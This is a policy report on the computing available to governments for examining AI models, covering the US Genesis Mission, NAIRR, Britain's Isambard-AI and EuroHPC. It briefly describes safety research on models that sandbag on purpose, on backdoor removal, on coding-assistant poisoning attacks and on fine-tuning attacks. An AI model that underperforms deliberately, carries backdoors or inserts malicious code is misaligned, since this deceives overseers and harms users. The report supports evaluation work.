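The department's list of its testing work includes no computing figures, so outsiders can't tell how much time the laboratories reserve for examining models. The public commitments to science are much clearer, and most now come under the Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in November 2025 to double the country's scientific productivity within a decade. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a platform that will connect supercomputers, laboratory equipment, data and AI systems.

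Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, put the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission at $5 billion. In July 2026 the department selected 278 projects after a $293 million call for applications, according to its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). Universities lead 168 of them and national laboratories lead 87. The teams will get time on the laboratories' supercomputers, as well as AI models from industry partners. The largest project, on nuclear energy, will spend $60 million over three years, and its $20 million a year would exceed the US testing centre's entire budget for 2026.

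In *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, Amir (2026) calls Lux the first Genesis supercomputer. It will be used for problems such as nuclear fusion and weather prediction. NIST joined the Genesis Mission in August, but it is running two of its efforts through its centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026), which are separate from CAISSI.

Scientists could reasonably object if testers took much of their computing time. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reports that the mission's director, Darío Gil, has already had to deny that his office is diverting other research funds to Genesis. But a small, fixed reservation would do little harm. The department could set aside 5–10% of one classified machine's time for examinations and let scientists use it whenever no test is running, provided they give it up at a day's notice.

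A June 2026 presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, orders a "compute roadmap", a plan to give national security agencies enough computing power to run advanced AI. According to Horizon, Kratsios and the White House budget office lead the plan. The Energy Department supports it by commissioning high-security computing facilities and an AI "test range" for national security uses. These facilities could ease the shortage of chips on classified networks.

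The roadmap's main purpose is to help agencies use AI. The same memorandum tells the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*). A test range built to help agencies use AI might check whether a model can analyse satellite images reliably, but not whether it could help a terrorist. The memorandum doesn't mention the Commerce Department, so CAISSI may have no claim on the new computers unless the roadmap gives it one.

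### Whether a laboratory can judge a model it uses

Los Alamos said in August 2025 that staff across the national laboratories regularly used OpenAI's models for hundreds of applications. If its testers found a serious flaw in one of those models, they might delay their colleagues' work and embarrass managers who had praised the partnership. NNSA is in a similar position with Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the two organizations' partnership also aimed to find safe ways to use Claude in top secret environments. Companies' gifts to the Genesis Mission add to this dependence.

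A laboratory that uses a model also has good reason to look for some of its faults, because it would be among the first to suffer if the model leaked secrets or invented results. Regular users also learn how to get good work out of a model, a skill testers need. But the laboratory's incentive is mostly to check that the model is safe and useful internally, and it has less reason to check whether a stranger could misuse the public version.

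There isn't much evidence of actual bias. The Los Alamos biologists received access and technical help from OpenAI, but the laboratory paid for the study, and the biologists openly reported its weak statistics and the model's mistakes in their paper. The overconfident summary came from the laboratory's publicity. This suggests that the government should worry more about who announces the results than about the scientists' honesty. It could let the testers publish their unclassified findings without approval from the managers responsible for the partnership.

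A second laboratory could also check the work. Los Alamos and Livermore have long reviewed each other's nuclear weapons, so they know how to criticise a rival's classified work. But Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia all use OpenAI's model on Venado, so a reviewer with no stake in that partnership would have to come from outside the three weapons laboratories.

### Other research centres as assessors

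Liu's proposal for independent assessors of the NSA's benchmark relies on federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which the government funds and outside organisations run. Most of the Energy Department's laboratories have this status too, but Liu has in mind centres that work for the Defense Department. Writing for the Federation of American Scientists, she names four:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
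- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

Under Liu's proposal, the Defense Department would designate qualified centres as assessors. Liu bases this on FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service and government officials decide whether to authorise it. The four centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

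That makes them more independent of the companies, but not of the government. Liu counts the centres' existing relationships with the agencies behind the benchmark as an advantage because work could start quickly, but those relationships could also make a centre reluctant to criticise its main customer. The clearest case is the Center for Communications and Computing. The NSA sponsors it, so it would be a poor choice to check whether the NSA had set its threshold correctly.

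FFRDC status doesn't guarantee independence from developers either. Los Alamos, an FFRDC, has become a heavy user of OpenAI's models. The government would need to ask each centre which models its staff use, what free access or computing it receives, and whether it develops products with an AI company.

The centres would also have to compete with CAISSI for scarce elicitation engineers, and sending a model's weights to more sites would raise the risk of theft. Both problems would be smaller if the centres checked only the benchmark, the test settings and a sample of the records, since they would not need their own copy of the model.

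## National research computing programmes for outside researchers

University researchers can check and improve a government's tests without joining its staff, but few universities own enough chips to run a large model many times. Some governments therefore give outside researchers free time on public machines. In the United States, the main such programme for AI is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research.

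A small testing centre can't develop every method it needs, so outside researchers can help. Kapoor and colleagues, working through a project based at Princeton University, found silent harness failures that could just as easily spoil a government's results. Academics can also publish when officials cannot, and researchers who use NAIRR must make their results public. Government testing bodies will later want to hire students who have learned to run large models at a university.

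The administration has accepted part of this argument. Its 2025 AI Action Plan recommended that NIST, CAISI, NSF and the Energy Department build a national "ecosystem" for AI evaluations, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). But most academics will never see an unreleased model or a classified test question, so their work mainly helps with test methods and open-weight models.

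### From a task force to a pilot

Congress asked for a study of a national AI research resource in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. A task force of experts from government, universities and private organisations worked from June 2021 to April 2023. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI led to a two-year pilot, which NSF launched in January 2024. The Center for AI Policy's *A Potential Force-Multiplier for AI Research Investments* puts the pilot's federal funding at $30 million, less than the value of the computing and services that companies pledged.

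In its call for proposals, the NAIRR Pilot initially gave priority to safety research, such as defending models against attack and making sure they obey safety guarantees, and considered fields such as healthcare only secondarily. The pilot awarded access to its first 35 projects in May 2024, 27 on NSF-funded machines and eight on the Energy Department's, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024). Reviewers had approved of about 50 projects, but NSF's director said there was not enough computing for all of them, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*.

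By April 2025 the programme had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects (Antypas, 2025, *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*). By September 2026 NSF counted over 800.

### How a researcher gets computing time

Applicants must work at an eligible organisation in the United States, but most of the machines are open to non-citizens. Federal agencies and federally funded research centres can apply too, according to Microsoft Research's *National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (2025), so the government's own testing centre or a national laboratory could in principle ask for time like anyone else. Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, describe the process:

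1. The researcher writes a proposal of up to three pages, including a detailed calculation of the computing the project needs.
2. At least two reviewers judge whether the project is feasible, whether it fits the programme's focus areas and whether the calculation adds up. Reviews take place about once a month.
3. A committee with a representative of every organisation that supplies resources matches the chosen projects to machines. It may change the amount or offer a different machine.
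4. The researcher gets a decision within three months, and access to the machine one to three weeks later.
5. The researcher has up to 12 months to use the time and must make the results openly available.

This is far too slow for a newly announced model, because an applicant could wait almost four months, while the federal pre-release review lasts at most 30 days. A smaller "start-up" allocation takes two weeks to approve and gives up to three months on one machine, but setting up the account and software could use up the rest of the 30 days. NSF could avoid these delays by giving a few experienced teams a standing allocation to use whenever someone releases an important open-weight model.

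The committee could also cause problems for anyone who wants to examine a company's model, because some of the companies that supply resources also develop models. Researchers can have their proposals hidden from the private suppliers only if they request government-funded machines alone, which excludes anyone who needs a company's own model or cloud service.

### A typical award against one frontier evaluation

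The NAIRR Pilot sets no upper limit on requests, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, so awards vary widely. One of the first awards gave a team at the University of Utah 20,000 hours on Delta, a supercomputer in Illinois, to test ways of compressing language models. Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, include two example proposals that they rate as excellent. One is for 50,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips and time on another machine, and the other is for $16,000 to spend on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

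Suppose the researchers wanted to run the 200 hacking tasks from the earlier example. The smaller version uses 10 billion tokens and about 14,000 hours on H100-class chips, and the larger one needs ten times as much. In the first of Michael and Middelkoop's examples, an H100 works about twice as fast as an A100, so 20,000 A100 hours equal about 10,000 H100 hours. The table assumes that Utah's hours were on A100s and model access costs $5 per million tokens.

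| Award or request | What it provides | Share of the 10-billion-token test | Share of the 100-billion-token test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utah's award** | About 10,000 H100 hours | 71% | 7% |
| **Example chip request** | About 25,000 H100 hours | 179% | 18% |
| **Example request for model access** | 3.2 billion tokens | 32% | 3% |

An award of this size could therefore pay for most or all of a modest evaluation, but only a small part of one that gives the model enough tokens to reach its best performance. The money for model access would cover about three attempts at each task instead of ten.

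Even the modest evaluation may be hard to run in practice. An A100 has 40 or 80 GB of memory, so it would take at least 13 of them just to store a trillion-parameter model. The awards also don't include salaries, which researchers generally pay from other grants. The ten-person team in the earlier example costs about $270,000 for four weeks, while Utah's chip time would be worth about $25,000 at $2.50 per H100 hour.

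The awards suit research on testing methods much better. The sandbagging experiment by Taylor and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model, which fits on one or two modern chips. With 20,000 hours, a university team could repeat an experiment on a model of that size many times and vary the conditions. Such repeated tests are the most important thing missing from the evidence on sandbagging.

### Total capacity

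*The NAIRR Pilot*, an analysis by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the pilot's initial capacity was equivalent to about 5,000 H100 chips. But 87.5% of this came from Summit, an ageing Energy Department supercomputer due to be retired in October 2024. The remaining machines were equivalent to about 625 H100s, while Meta planned to have bought more than 350,000 by the end of that year. Many of the machines were also in use for other science.

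NSF has since added newer chips. By January 2026, the federally supported machines on Dahan and colleagues' list contained 1,360 chips of the H100 generation, although NAIRR projects get only part of their time. Delta and its sister machine DeltaAI together supply NAIRR projects with the equivalent of 2.6 million A100 hours a year, according to ACCESS's *Investing in the Future of Research*. That equals about 300 A100s running continuously, enough for about 93 of the smaller evaluations or nine of the larger ones if nobody used the machines for anything else. The new hardware includes eight H200 servers, each just large enough to hold a trillion-parameter model.

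The programme could therefore support a few thorough evaluations of large open-weight models each year. It currently spreads its capacity across hundreds of projects, which makes sense for a research programme but leaves no team with enough for a frontier-scale test.

### How much of the work concerns safety

The programme's headline figures don't sort projects by purpose, but a reasonable guess is that 10–20% of the 800 projects, or 80–160, concern safety, evaluation or interpretability (the study of how models work internally).

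The lower end comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues*, which found that about 10–15% of the AI funding in a random sample of NSF computer science grants from 2018 to 2022 supported "trustworthy AI", a category that also includes privacy and fairness. NAIRR's share is probably somewhat higher because its first call favoured safety. Lists of selected projects are less reliable. Three of the five projects featured in NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* concern security, interpretability or evaluation, but NSF chose them for publicity. Microsoft Research describes seven finalists for its own awards under the pilot, and only one mentions trust and security, in a project mainly about chip design.

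Safety is also no longer the top priority. Interpretability, security and trust are now grouped with scientific discovery in one of six focus areas. The other five include automation, simulation and workforce training.

Some of the safety projects have produced results that government testers could use. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette built MalInstructCoder to test whether an attacker could make an AI coding assistant insert malicious code into otherwise normal-looking work. NSF says the team uncovered a new risk, in which attackers target the assistant itself instead of the software it writes. A tester who checked only whether the assistant's programs ran correctly could miss such an attack.

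A University of Washington project, *Effective Backdoor Mitigation Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, studied how to remove backdoors from models. It found that a removal method that works on one model may fail on another pre-trained with a different objective. This matters for foreign open-weight models, whose developers may not disclose how they trained them.

A start-up allocation can be enough to create a new evaluation. Researchers at Cornell University used one for KnotGym, a simulated environment in which models look at pictures of rope and try to tie, untie or rearrange knots. The models did well at simple untying but got worse as the knots became more complex. These results provide little evidence about dangerous abilities, but governments need the same skill of building tests whose difficulty rises in steps to evaluate models on hacking or biology.

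### Studying the inside of large open-weight models

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an NSF project at Northeastern University, lets researchers study a large model's internal activity without setting up the model themselves. It uses NAIRR resources and the DeltaAI machine. Antypas describes it as a way to "probe and alter internals of trillion-parameter AI models".

NDIF's servers keep an open-weight model loaded. On an ordinary computer, a researcher writes a short program that specifies which layers of the model to read or change, then sends it to the servers. The servers run the model on the researcher's text, make the changes partway through the calculation, and return the requested numbers. For example, a researcher who suspects that a pattern of activity causes refusals can suppress it and see whether the model still refuses.

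Sharing saves a great deal of hardware, because many researchers can use one loaded copy of a model instead of each filling a server with their own. They can also do much of the analysis on the servers and download only the results instead of terabytes of saved activity.

NDIF can't do any of this for a closed model, because it doesn't have the weights. Researchers can develop a probe on an open model and hope that it works on a closed one, but only the closed model's developer can let them check. The developer could run a similar service on its own machines, much as Casper and colleagues proposed in 2024. NDIF is good evidence that researchers can work this way, but it has not had to solve the security problem, because the weights it hosts are free to download. A company would have to make sure that outsiders couldn't use its service to reconstruct a secret model piece by piece.

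Even for open models, NDIF mainly lets researchers run and inspect them. Retraining was the most effective method in the sandbagging experiment, but researchers who want to retrain a model will usually need their own chips. A government with classified questions would also have to keep them off a shared university system.

### After the pilot

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but Government Executive (2026) reported in September that NAIRR was becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure. On September 1, the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that NSF had awarded it $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations Center*).

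The award, about $7 million a year, pays for a national portal, user support, training and coordination among suppliers. The amount of computing available will depend on what agencies and companies contribute. Bruch also reports that the centre is aligned with the science-focused Genesis Mission, which could lower the priority of safety research further.

NAIRR has no law of its own to protect it from a change of priorities. The CREATE AI Act would formally establish it. The House Science Committee passed the bill in 2024, and members reintroduced it in 2025. The bill was still pending in January 2026 and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

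### California and Canada

Besides imposing duties on large developers, California's SB 53 provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. It sets up a group of experts to design the cluster, which would preferably be housed within the University of California, and to report to the legislature by January 1, 2027. The law doesn't pay for any chips, and these provisions take effect only if the legislature funds them. CalCompute could eventually give researchers a source of computing that doesn't depend on the federal government, but its designers would have to reserve time for safety work to avoid NAIRR's drift towards general science.

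Canada has a more established system, which serves researchers in every field. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) holds an annual competition for time on national machines, with separate reviews of each project's technical needs and scientific merit. It scales requests for chips to fit the supply, and teams that need less than a minimum amount use whatever capacity is free. The Alliance also publishes the monetary value of its awards, which makes it easier to see how much public computing power goes to researchers. But an annual competition is even less suited than NAIRR's monthly reviews to examining a model that appears without warning.

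## Public AI supercomputers in the UK and the EU

Britain and the EU both own supercomputers with thousands of AI chips. Britain guarantees its AI Security Institute a share of its machines. The EU's largest machine is more than four times the size of Britain's largest, but the EU AI Office has not announced a reserved share of any machine.

### Britain's AI Research Resource

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a group of public machines that British researchers and smaller companies can use for free. The largest is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, with 5,448 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, each of which combines a conventional processor with an H100-generation AI chip. The full machine opened to users in August 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel chips.

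Isambard-AI's designers put its speed at over 21 exaflops, or 21 billion billion operations per second (Alam, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC*). This is the chips' theoretical top speed for arithmetic on one-byte numbers. At the rate of useful work assumed earlier for an H100-class chip, the whole machine would run at about a tenth of that speed.

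The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) promises to raise the AIRR's capacity from 21 to 420 exaflops by 2030, at a cost of over £1 billion. The government plans to buy some of this capacity as dedicated supercomputers and rent the rest from cloud companies. It has also set aside up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh, due in 2027, which will run AI workloads and scientific simulations.

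The main addition so far is Zenith, a Cambridge machine that uses AMD's MI355X chips. The government paid £36 million to raise the Cambridge centre's capacity sixfold, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026). Zenith officially launched in June 2026, and its first users started work in August. Since £36 million is less than 4% of the promised £1 billion, most of the growth is probably still to come. Under the roadmap, annual spending is expected to peak at over £300 million in 2029.

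Outside researchers apply through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder. The table compares its recent offers with the earlier example's larger test budget of 100 billion tokens and about 140,000 chip-hours. The first three rows come from the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* and the last from its *AI open access call*.

| Route | Who could apply | Chip-hours per project | Share of the larger test |
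|---|---|---|---|
| **Gateway** | Universities, companies and other UK organisations | Up to 10,000 in three months | 7% |
| **Rapid Access** | Small and medium-sized UK companies | Up to 20,000 in three months | 14% |
| **Innovator** (closed in January 2026) | Larger university and company teams | 50,000–150,000 in six months | 36–107% |
| **Open access call** (closed by September 2026) | UK researchers and AI developers | 50,000–1.4 million in 6 or 12 months | 36–1,000% |

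None of these routes is meant for examining models, though some could be used for it. A university could present an evaluation as fundamental research under Gateway, and a start-up could develop a testing product under Rapid Access. The open access call offered by far the most computing time, but its priorities were scientific fields such as nuclear fusion, medicine and materials. A call in June 2025 was more promising for testers because its priorities included fundamental AI research and AI for national security.

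Eligible teams can't count on getting computing time. Startup Mag reports that the Innovator route gave the best bids priority and could use a partial lottery to choose among mid-ranked ones. A lottery is a fair way to allocate scarce computing time, but a team that has to examine a particular model next month needs more dependable access.

### What UK AISI can use

UK AISI doesn't have to enter these competitions. In 2023 the government promised its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, priority access to Isambard-AI and Dawn. The 2025 roadmap guarantees the institute a "dedicated track", whose capacity it can divide among its own projects. The guarantee doesn't specify a number of chips or hours, so outsiders can't tell what share of the AIRR the institute gets.

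The institute says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of computing, which appears to be more than it can use today. The figure includes the national exascale programme as well as the AIRR, and the government expects to have invested only about £350 million in Isambard-AI and Dawn by 2030. Much of the £1.5 billion must therefore be for machines that are new or not yet built.

The institute has a budget of £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for it in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but did not say how many years it would cover. If the money covers three years, the annual budget would rise by about 60%, to £106 million. The extra funding may help the institute's examinations more than extra chips would, because it can pay for testers.

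The institute is also changing departments. In July 2026 a minister told Parliament that it would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, while UKRI would go to a new business and science department, Computer Weekly reported. The institute will be closer to the prime minister but further from the officials who allocate time on the supercomputers. A written guarantee of a specific amount of computing time would therefore matter more than before.

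### Two safety studies on Isambard-AI

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is an example of how a public supercomputer can be useful. Researchers from UK AISI and EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, tested whether an open-weight model would be harder to retrain for misuse if it had never been trained on text about dangerous biology.

1. A program searched the training data for words associated with biological threats. In one version of the filter, it removed every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the total. In another, a classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones.
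2. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the filtered data and some on all of it.
3. Acting as attackers, the researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed.

The filtered models learned little from the attack and performed just as well on unrelated subjects. They resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with earlier protections. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and no defence in the study withstood an attack that combined such prompts with fine-tuning.

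The researchers trained the models elsewhere and ran the attacks on Isambard-AI. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, so the four attacks on a model used about 136 chip-hours. Training one of these models would take about 16,000 chip-hours by the formula used earlier, more than 100 times as much as the four attacks. A Gateway award would provide enough computing time for nearly 300 attacks.

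The institute also gives outside researchers some of its time on Isambard-AI. A team led by Geodesic Research, a safety research group, used it to study how bad behaviour spreads during training. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026), the team first taught a 120-billion-parameter model to associate harmful behaviour with a special setting, marked by an invented word. They then trained it to give risky advice in that setting. When they removed the word, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained without the first step.

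A simpler method, which openly instructed the model to give bad advice during training, worked better than the new one. The new method's results also did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. A university team with a handful of chips could not have discovered this, because it could not have trained the larger models. Conventional training of the 120-billion-parameter model takes about 20 of Isambard-AI's chips just to store what it needs.

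### EuroHPC, JUPITER and the AI Factories

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership of the EU, most European countries and private members, buys supercomputers and allocates time on them. Its largest machine, JUPITER, opened in September 2025 at the Jülich research centre in Germany. It has about 24,000 GH200 chips, the same type that Isambard-AI uses. Other EuroHPC machines include LEONARDO in Italy and LUMI in Finland.

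An AI Factory is a EuroHPC supercomputer with a support service that helps start-ups and researchers with data, training and software. EuroHPC had chosen 19 by October 2025. The Commission also plans up to five "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips, mainly to let European companies train very large models. It has proposed a €20 billion fund to help private consortia pay for them.

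Universities, public bodies and companies in the participating countries can apply for EuroHPC time. Research use is free. The AI Factories have separate routes for start-ups and smaller companies, and the smallest route offers up to 5,000 chip-hours. Britain is a member, so British researchers can use some of the machines. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), a university study of the stage at which language models' answers become less varied, used Isambard-AI and, under a EuroHPC development call, LEONARDO.

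That study suggests that research into how models behave is eligible, but EuroHPC has no separate category for routine examination. Reviewers of the main scientific calls score proposals on excellence, innovation and impact, so a team that wants to run last year's hacking tests on this year's model would probably score badly on innovation. Yet a regulator needs to repeat tests in this way to see whether the danger is growing.

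EuroHPC's founding regulation allows it to grant computing time without a competition, both to strategic EU initiatives and in emergencies. Destination Earth, a project that simulates the planet's climate, gets time this way, and the AI Office could make a reasonable case for the same treatment.

### What the EU AI Office has

The AI Office has just over 40 people in its safety unit. The office reportedly started with €46.5 million, moved from existing EU programmes, to cover all its work, including industrial policy. UK AISI gets more than that every year for research and testing alone.

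The office plans to buy much of its testing expertise. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for six contracts, worth about €9 million in total, to provide technical help with AI safety. They cover subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation, as well as software for testing AI agents. The contractors build tests and risk models that the office can use in its own evaluations. A single ten-person examination costs about $270,000 in salaries, so the €9 million would pay for only a few dozen, with nothing left for developing new tests.

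The office can make a developer run a model for its tests, so it needs its own machines mainly for open-weight models or for questions that the developer must not see. Even then, it could cover the larger test budget by renting chips for about $350,000, unless the questions were too sensitive for a commercial cloud.

### Public and private capacity

Companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation, studied about 500 AI supercomputers in 2025 and found that companies' share of their total performance had risen from 40% in 2019 to 80%. The largest, xAI's Colossus, had about 200,000 chips, nearly 37 times as many as Isambard-AI. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips together had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s. Isambard-AI and JUPITER together have about 0.2% of that.

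Britain's plans will not close the gap. The whole British programme in 2030, at 420 exaflops, would equal about 109,000 chips running at Isambard-AI's speed per chip, roughly half the size of Colossus in 2025. The UK government accepts in its roadmap that public machines will make up "only a small share" of the country's computing.

At the rate assumed earlier, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take Isambard-AI about 17 months, even if every chip worked on nothing else and none failed, and a developer would have replaced the model by then.

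The same machine could supply the larger test budget in about 26 hours, or in four weeks using 4% of its chips. JUPITER could supply it in four weeks using less than 1% of its chips. Tests are also easier to schedule than training, which needs thousands of chips to be free at once because they must constantly exchange results. An evaluation consists of thousands of separate attempts, which can run on small groups of chips as they become available.

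### Why testers struggle to use the machines

Most supercomputers work through a queue. A user submits a job that specifies how many chips it needs and for how long, and a program called a scheduler starts it when enough chips are free. Isambard-AI uses Slurm, a common scheduler, according to Alam and colleagues. Queuing keeps an expensive machine busy, but it suits hacking tests poorly because the model has to stay loaded and respond to the harness immediately, perhaps for days, while engineers fix problems and restart attempts. An operator can solve this by reserving chips for the testers, but this leaves some of them idle.

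Isambard-AI's hardware can also be awkward to use. Its chips are in groups of four, and each chip has 96 GB of fast memory. A trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter therefore needs three groups, linked by a network that is slower than the connections within a group. *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) reports a similar difficulty with a much smaller model. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on Isambard-AI had to be spread across six groups, which made it less efficient. Isambard-AI's conventional processors also use a different design from those in most servers, so some software needs rebuilding.

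This problem is getting smaller. Each of Zenith's AMD MI355X chips has 288 GB of memory, so four of them can hold a trillion-parameter model. Testers would have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips, but AMD's are common enough that many open-weight models already run on them.

Hacking tests pose a further difficulty because they use a cyber range, which needs virtual machines. Alam and colleagues explain that Isambard-AI gives users direct access to the hardware for speed, so its operators cannot readily rely on virtual machines to separate users. UK AISI could keep the range on its own cloud systems while the model runs in Bristol. But the harness would then need a connection between the two, and after the escapes of July 2026, UK AISI's security staff would want to monitor it closely.

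Isambard-AI cannot be used for the most sensitive work because it can take only Official material, the lowest of the British government's three levels of classification (Official, Secret and Top Secret). Its security is good for a university machine. Users get passes that soon expire, no administrator can control every part of the system, an outside firm watches for attacks around the clock, and the design makes it easier for people outside the Isambard team to cut off a suspicious user. The machine is suitable for open-weight models and ordinary test questions, but secret questions about weapons need a different computer.

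AIRR projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it, and the support they receive must comply with British subsidy law. Rapid Access covers products only before they reach the market, so an auditing firm could use it to develop a test but probably not to sell the test to customers.

The most serious obstacle is that public supercomputers don't have the best closed models. A developer would have to hand over its model's weights, and it is very unlikely to put them on a university machine with hundreds of users. Public machines are therefore mostly limited to open-weight models. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that the leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Testers can use open-weight models to prepare for abilities that closed models already have,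 but not to learn what the next closed model will do.

### Industrial policy and the case for a reserved share

These machines look much more like industrial policy than safety policy. The roadmap presents computing power mainly as a source of growth and national independence, and the EU's gigafactories are meant to help European companies catch up with American ones. Demand from companies is also high. In June 2026 the British government doubled the AIRR time available to start-ups backed by its Sovereign AI Fund. The fund had received over 200 applications for more than 67 million chip-hours in three months, according to its *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI can supply at most 48 million chip-hours in a year.

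With that kind of pressure, testing could easily lose out to start-ups, which bring jobs and give ministers somewhere to visit. A good examination may produce a confidential report that nobody outside government reads.

Sharing a public supercomputer gives testers access to a machine they could never have justified alone. UK AISI's whole annual budget would not have paid for Isambard-AI, and the institute needs only a small part of it. Sharing the machine with drug designers matters little, provided the institute gets its chips when a new model arrives. Under the roadmap, the AIRR should respond quickly to emergencies, including security threats, which gives the government grounds to interrupt other work.

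This reply is fairly convincing for Britain, where the institute has a guarantee and has used it to produce useful research, though it would be more so if the government published the guarantee's size. It doesn't yet hold for the EU, because the AI Office has no announced share of computing power. Reserving 1% of JUPITER, about 240 chips, would cover the larger test budget in less than four weeks.

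## Relying on compute and credits donated by AI companies

Governments own Isambard-AI and JUPITER, but American public programmes also rely on donations from AI companies. Most of these donations are credits, which researchers can spend only on the donor's chips, models or cloud services.

### How much depends on gifts

The NAIRR pilot began in January 2024 with contributions from 11 federal agencies and 25 private partners, according to FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support*. The National Science Foundation's list of partners includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, so researchers who want to study those companies' models may need the companies' help.

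The Genesis Mission, the federal programme to speed up science with AI, has attracted much larger gifts. Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that 11 partners pledged $2.4 billion to the mission's consortium on October 8, 2026. IANS's *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push* (2026) gives the amounts for the five largest donors, and Targeted News Service carried Amazon's announcement.

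| Donor | Programme | Pledge | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nvidia** | NAIRR pilot | $30 million over two years | $24 million of computing, plus other support such as software licences |
| **Microsoft** | NAIRR pilot | $20 million | Cloud credits |
| **OpenAI** | NAIRR pilot | Up to $1.25 million | Mostly model credits for research on safety, evaluation and social effects |
| **Anthropic** | NAIRR pilot | Access for 10 researchers | Use of Claude for work on climate change |
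| **Nvidia** | Genesis | $1 billion over five years | University research, quantum computing and laboratory infrastructure |
| **AMD** | Genesis | $500 million | AI tools and credits |
| **OpenAI** | Genesis | $200 million | AI tools and credits |
| **Anthropic** | Genesis | $150 million over three years | AI tools and credits |
| **Google** | Genesis | $150 million | AI tools and credits |
| **Amazon** | Genesis | Up to $50 million over three years | Cloud credits |

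Nvidia and Microsoft together pledged $50 million to the NAIRR pilot, more than the $30 million in federal funding. Of the pledged amount, $44 million was for computing, which would rent about 1,000 H100-class chips for two years at the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier. CSET put the total for all the pilot's initial machines, excluding the ageing Summit, at about 625. Cloud prices were higher in 2024, so the donations probably paid for fewer than 1,000 chips, but still a large share of the modern hardware.

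The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) announces more than $5 billion in federal commitments. The Genesis pledges equal almost half that amount. Nvidia's pledge averages $200 million a year, which is more than the $159 million total for the 12 project awards described in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

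These totals are rough. Nvidia has not published an itemised breakdown, according to Lilly (2026) in *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race*. In July the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in partner commitments, which included credits, expertise and direct funding, and Google Cloud (2026) pledged $40 million in tokens and cloud credits. It is unclear whether the October figures include these earlier promises, so adding the two together could count some gifts twice.

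The Genesis gifts support science and do little to help the government examine models, but other gifts directly support safety research and testing. UK AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, began in July 2025 with £15 million and offered researchers up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits. OpenAI later gave the project £5.6 million. METR has accepted free model access and credits from developers, though it says it takes no payment from them for its evaluations. Free usage is worth a lot to a small testing body. The larger test budget, $500,000, is about 3% of the American centre's funding for 2026.

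### Why a credit is not cash

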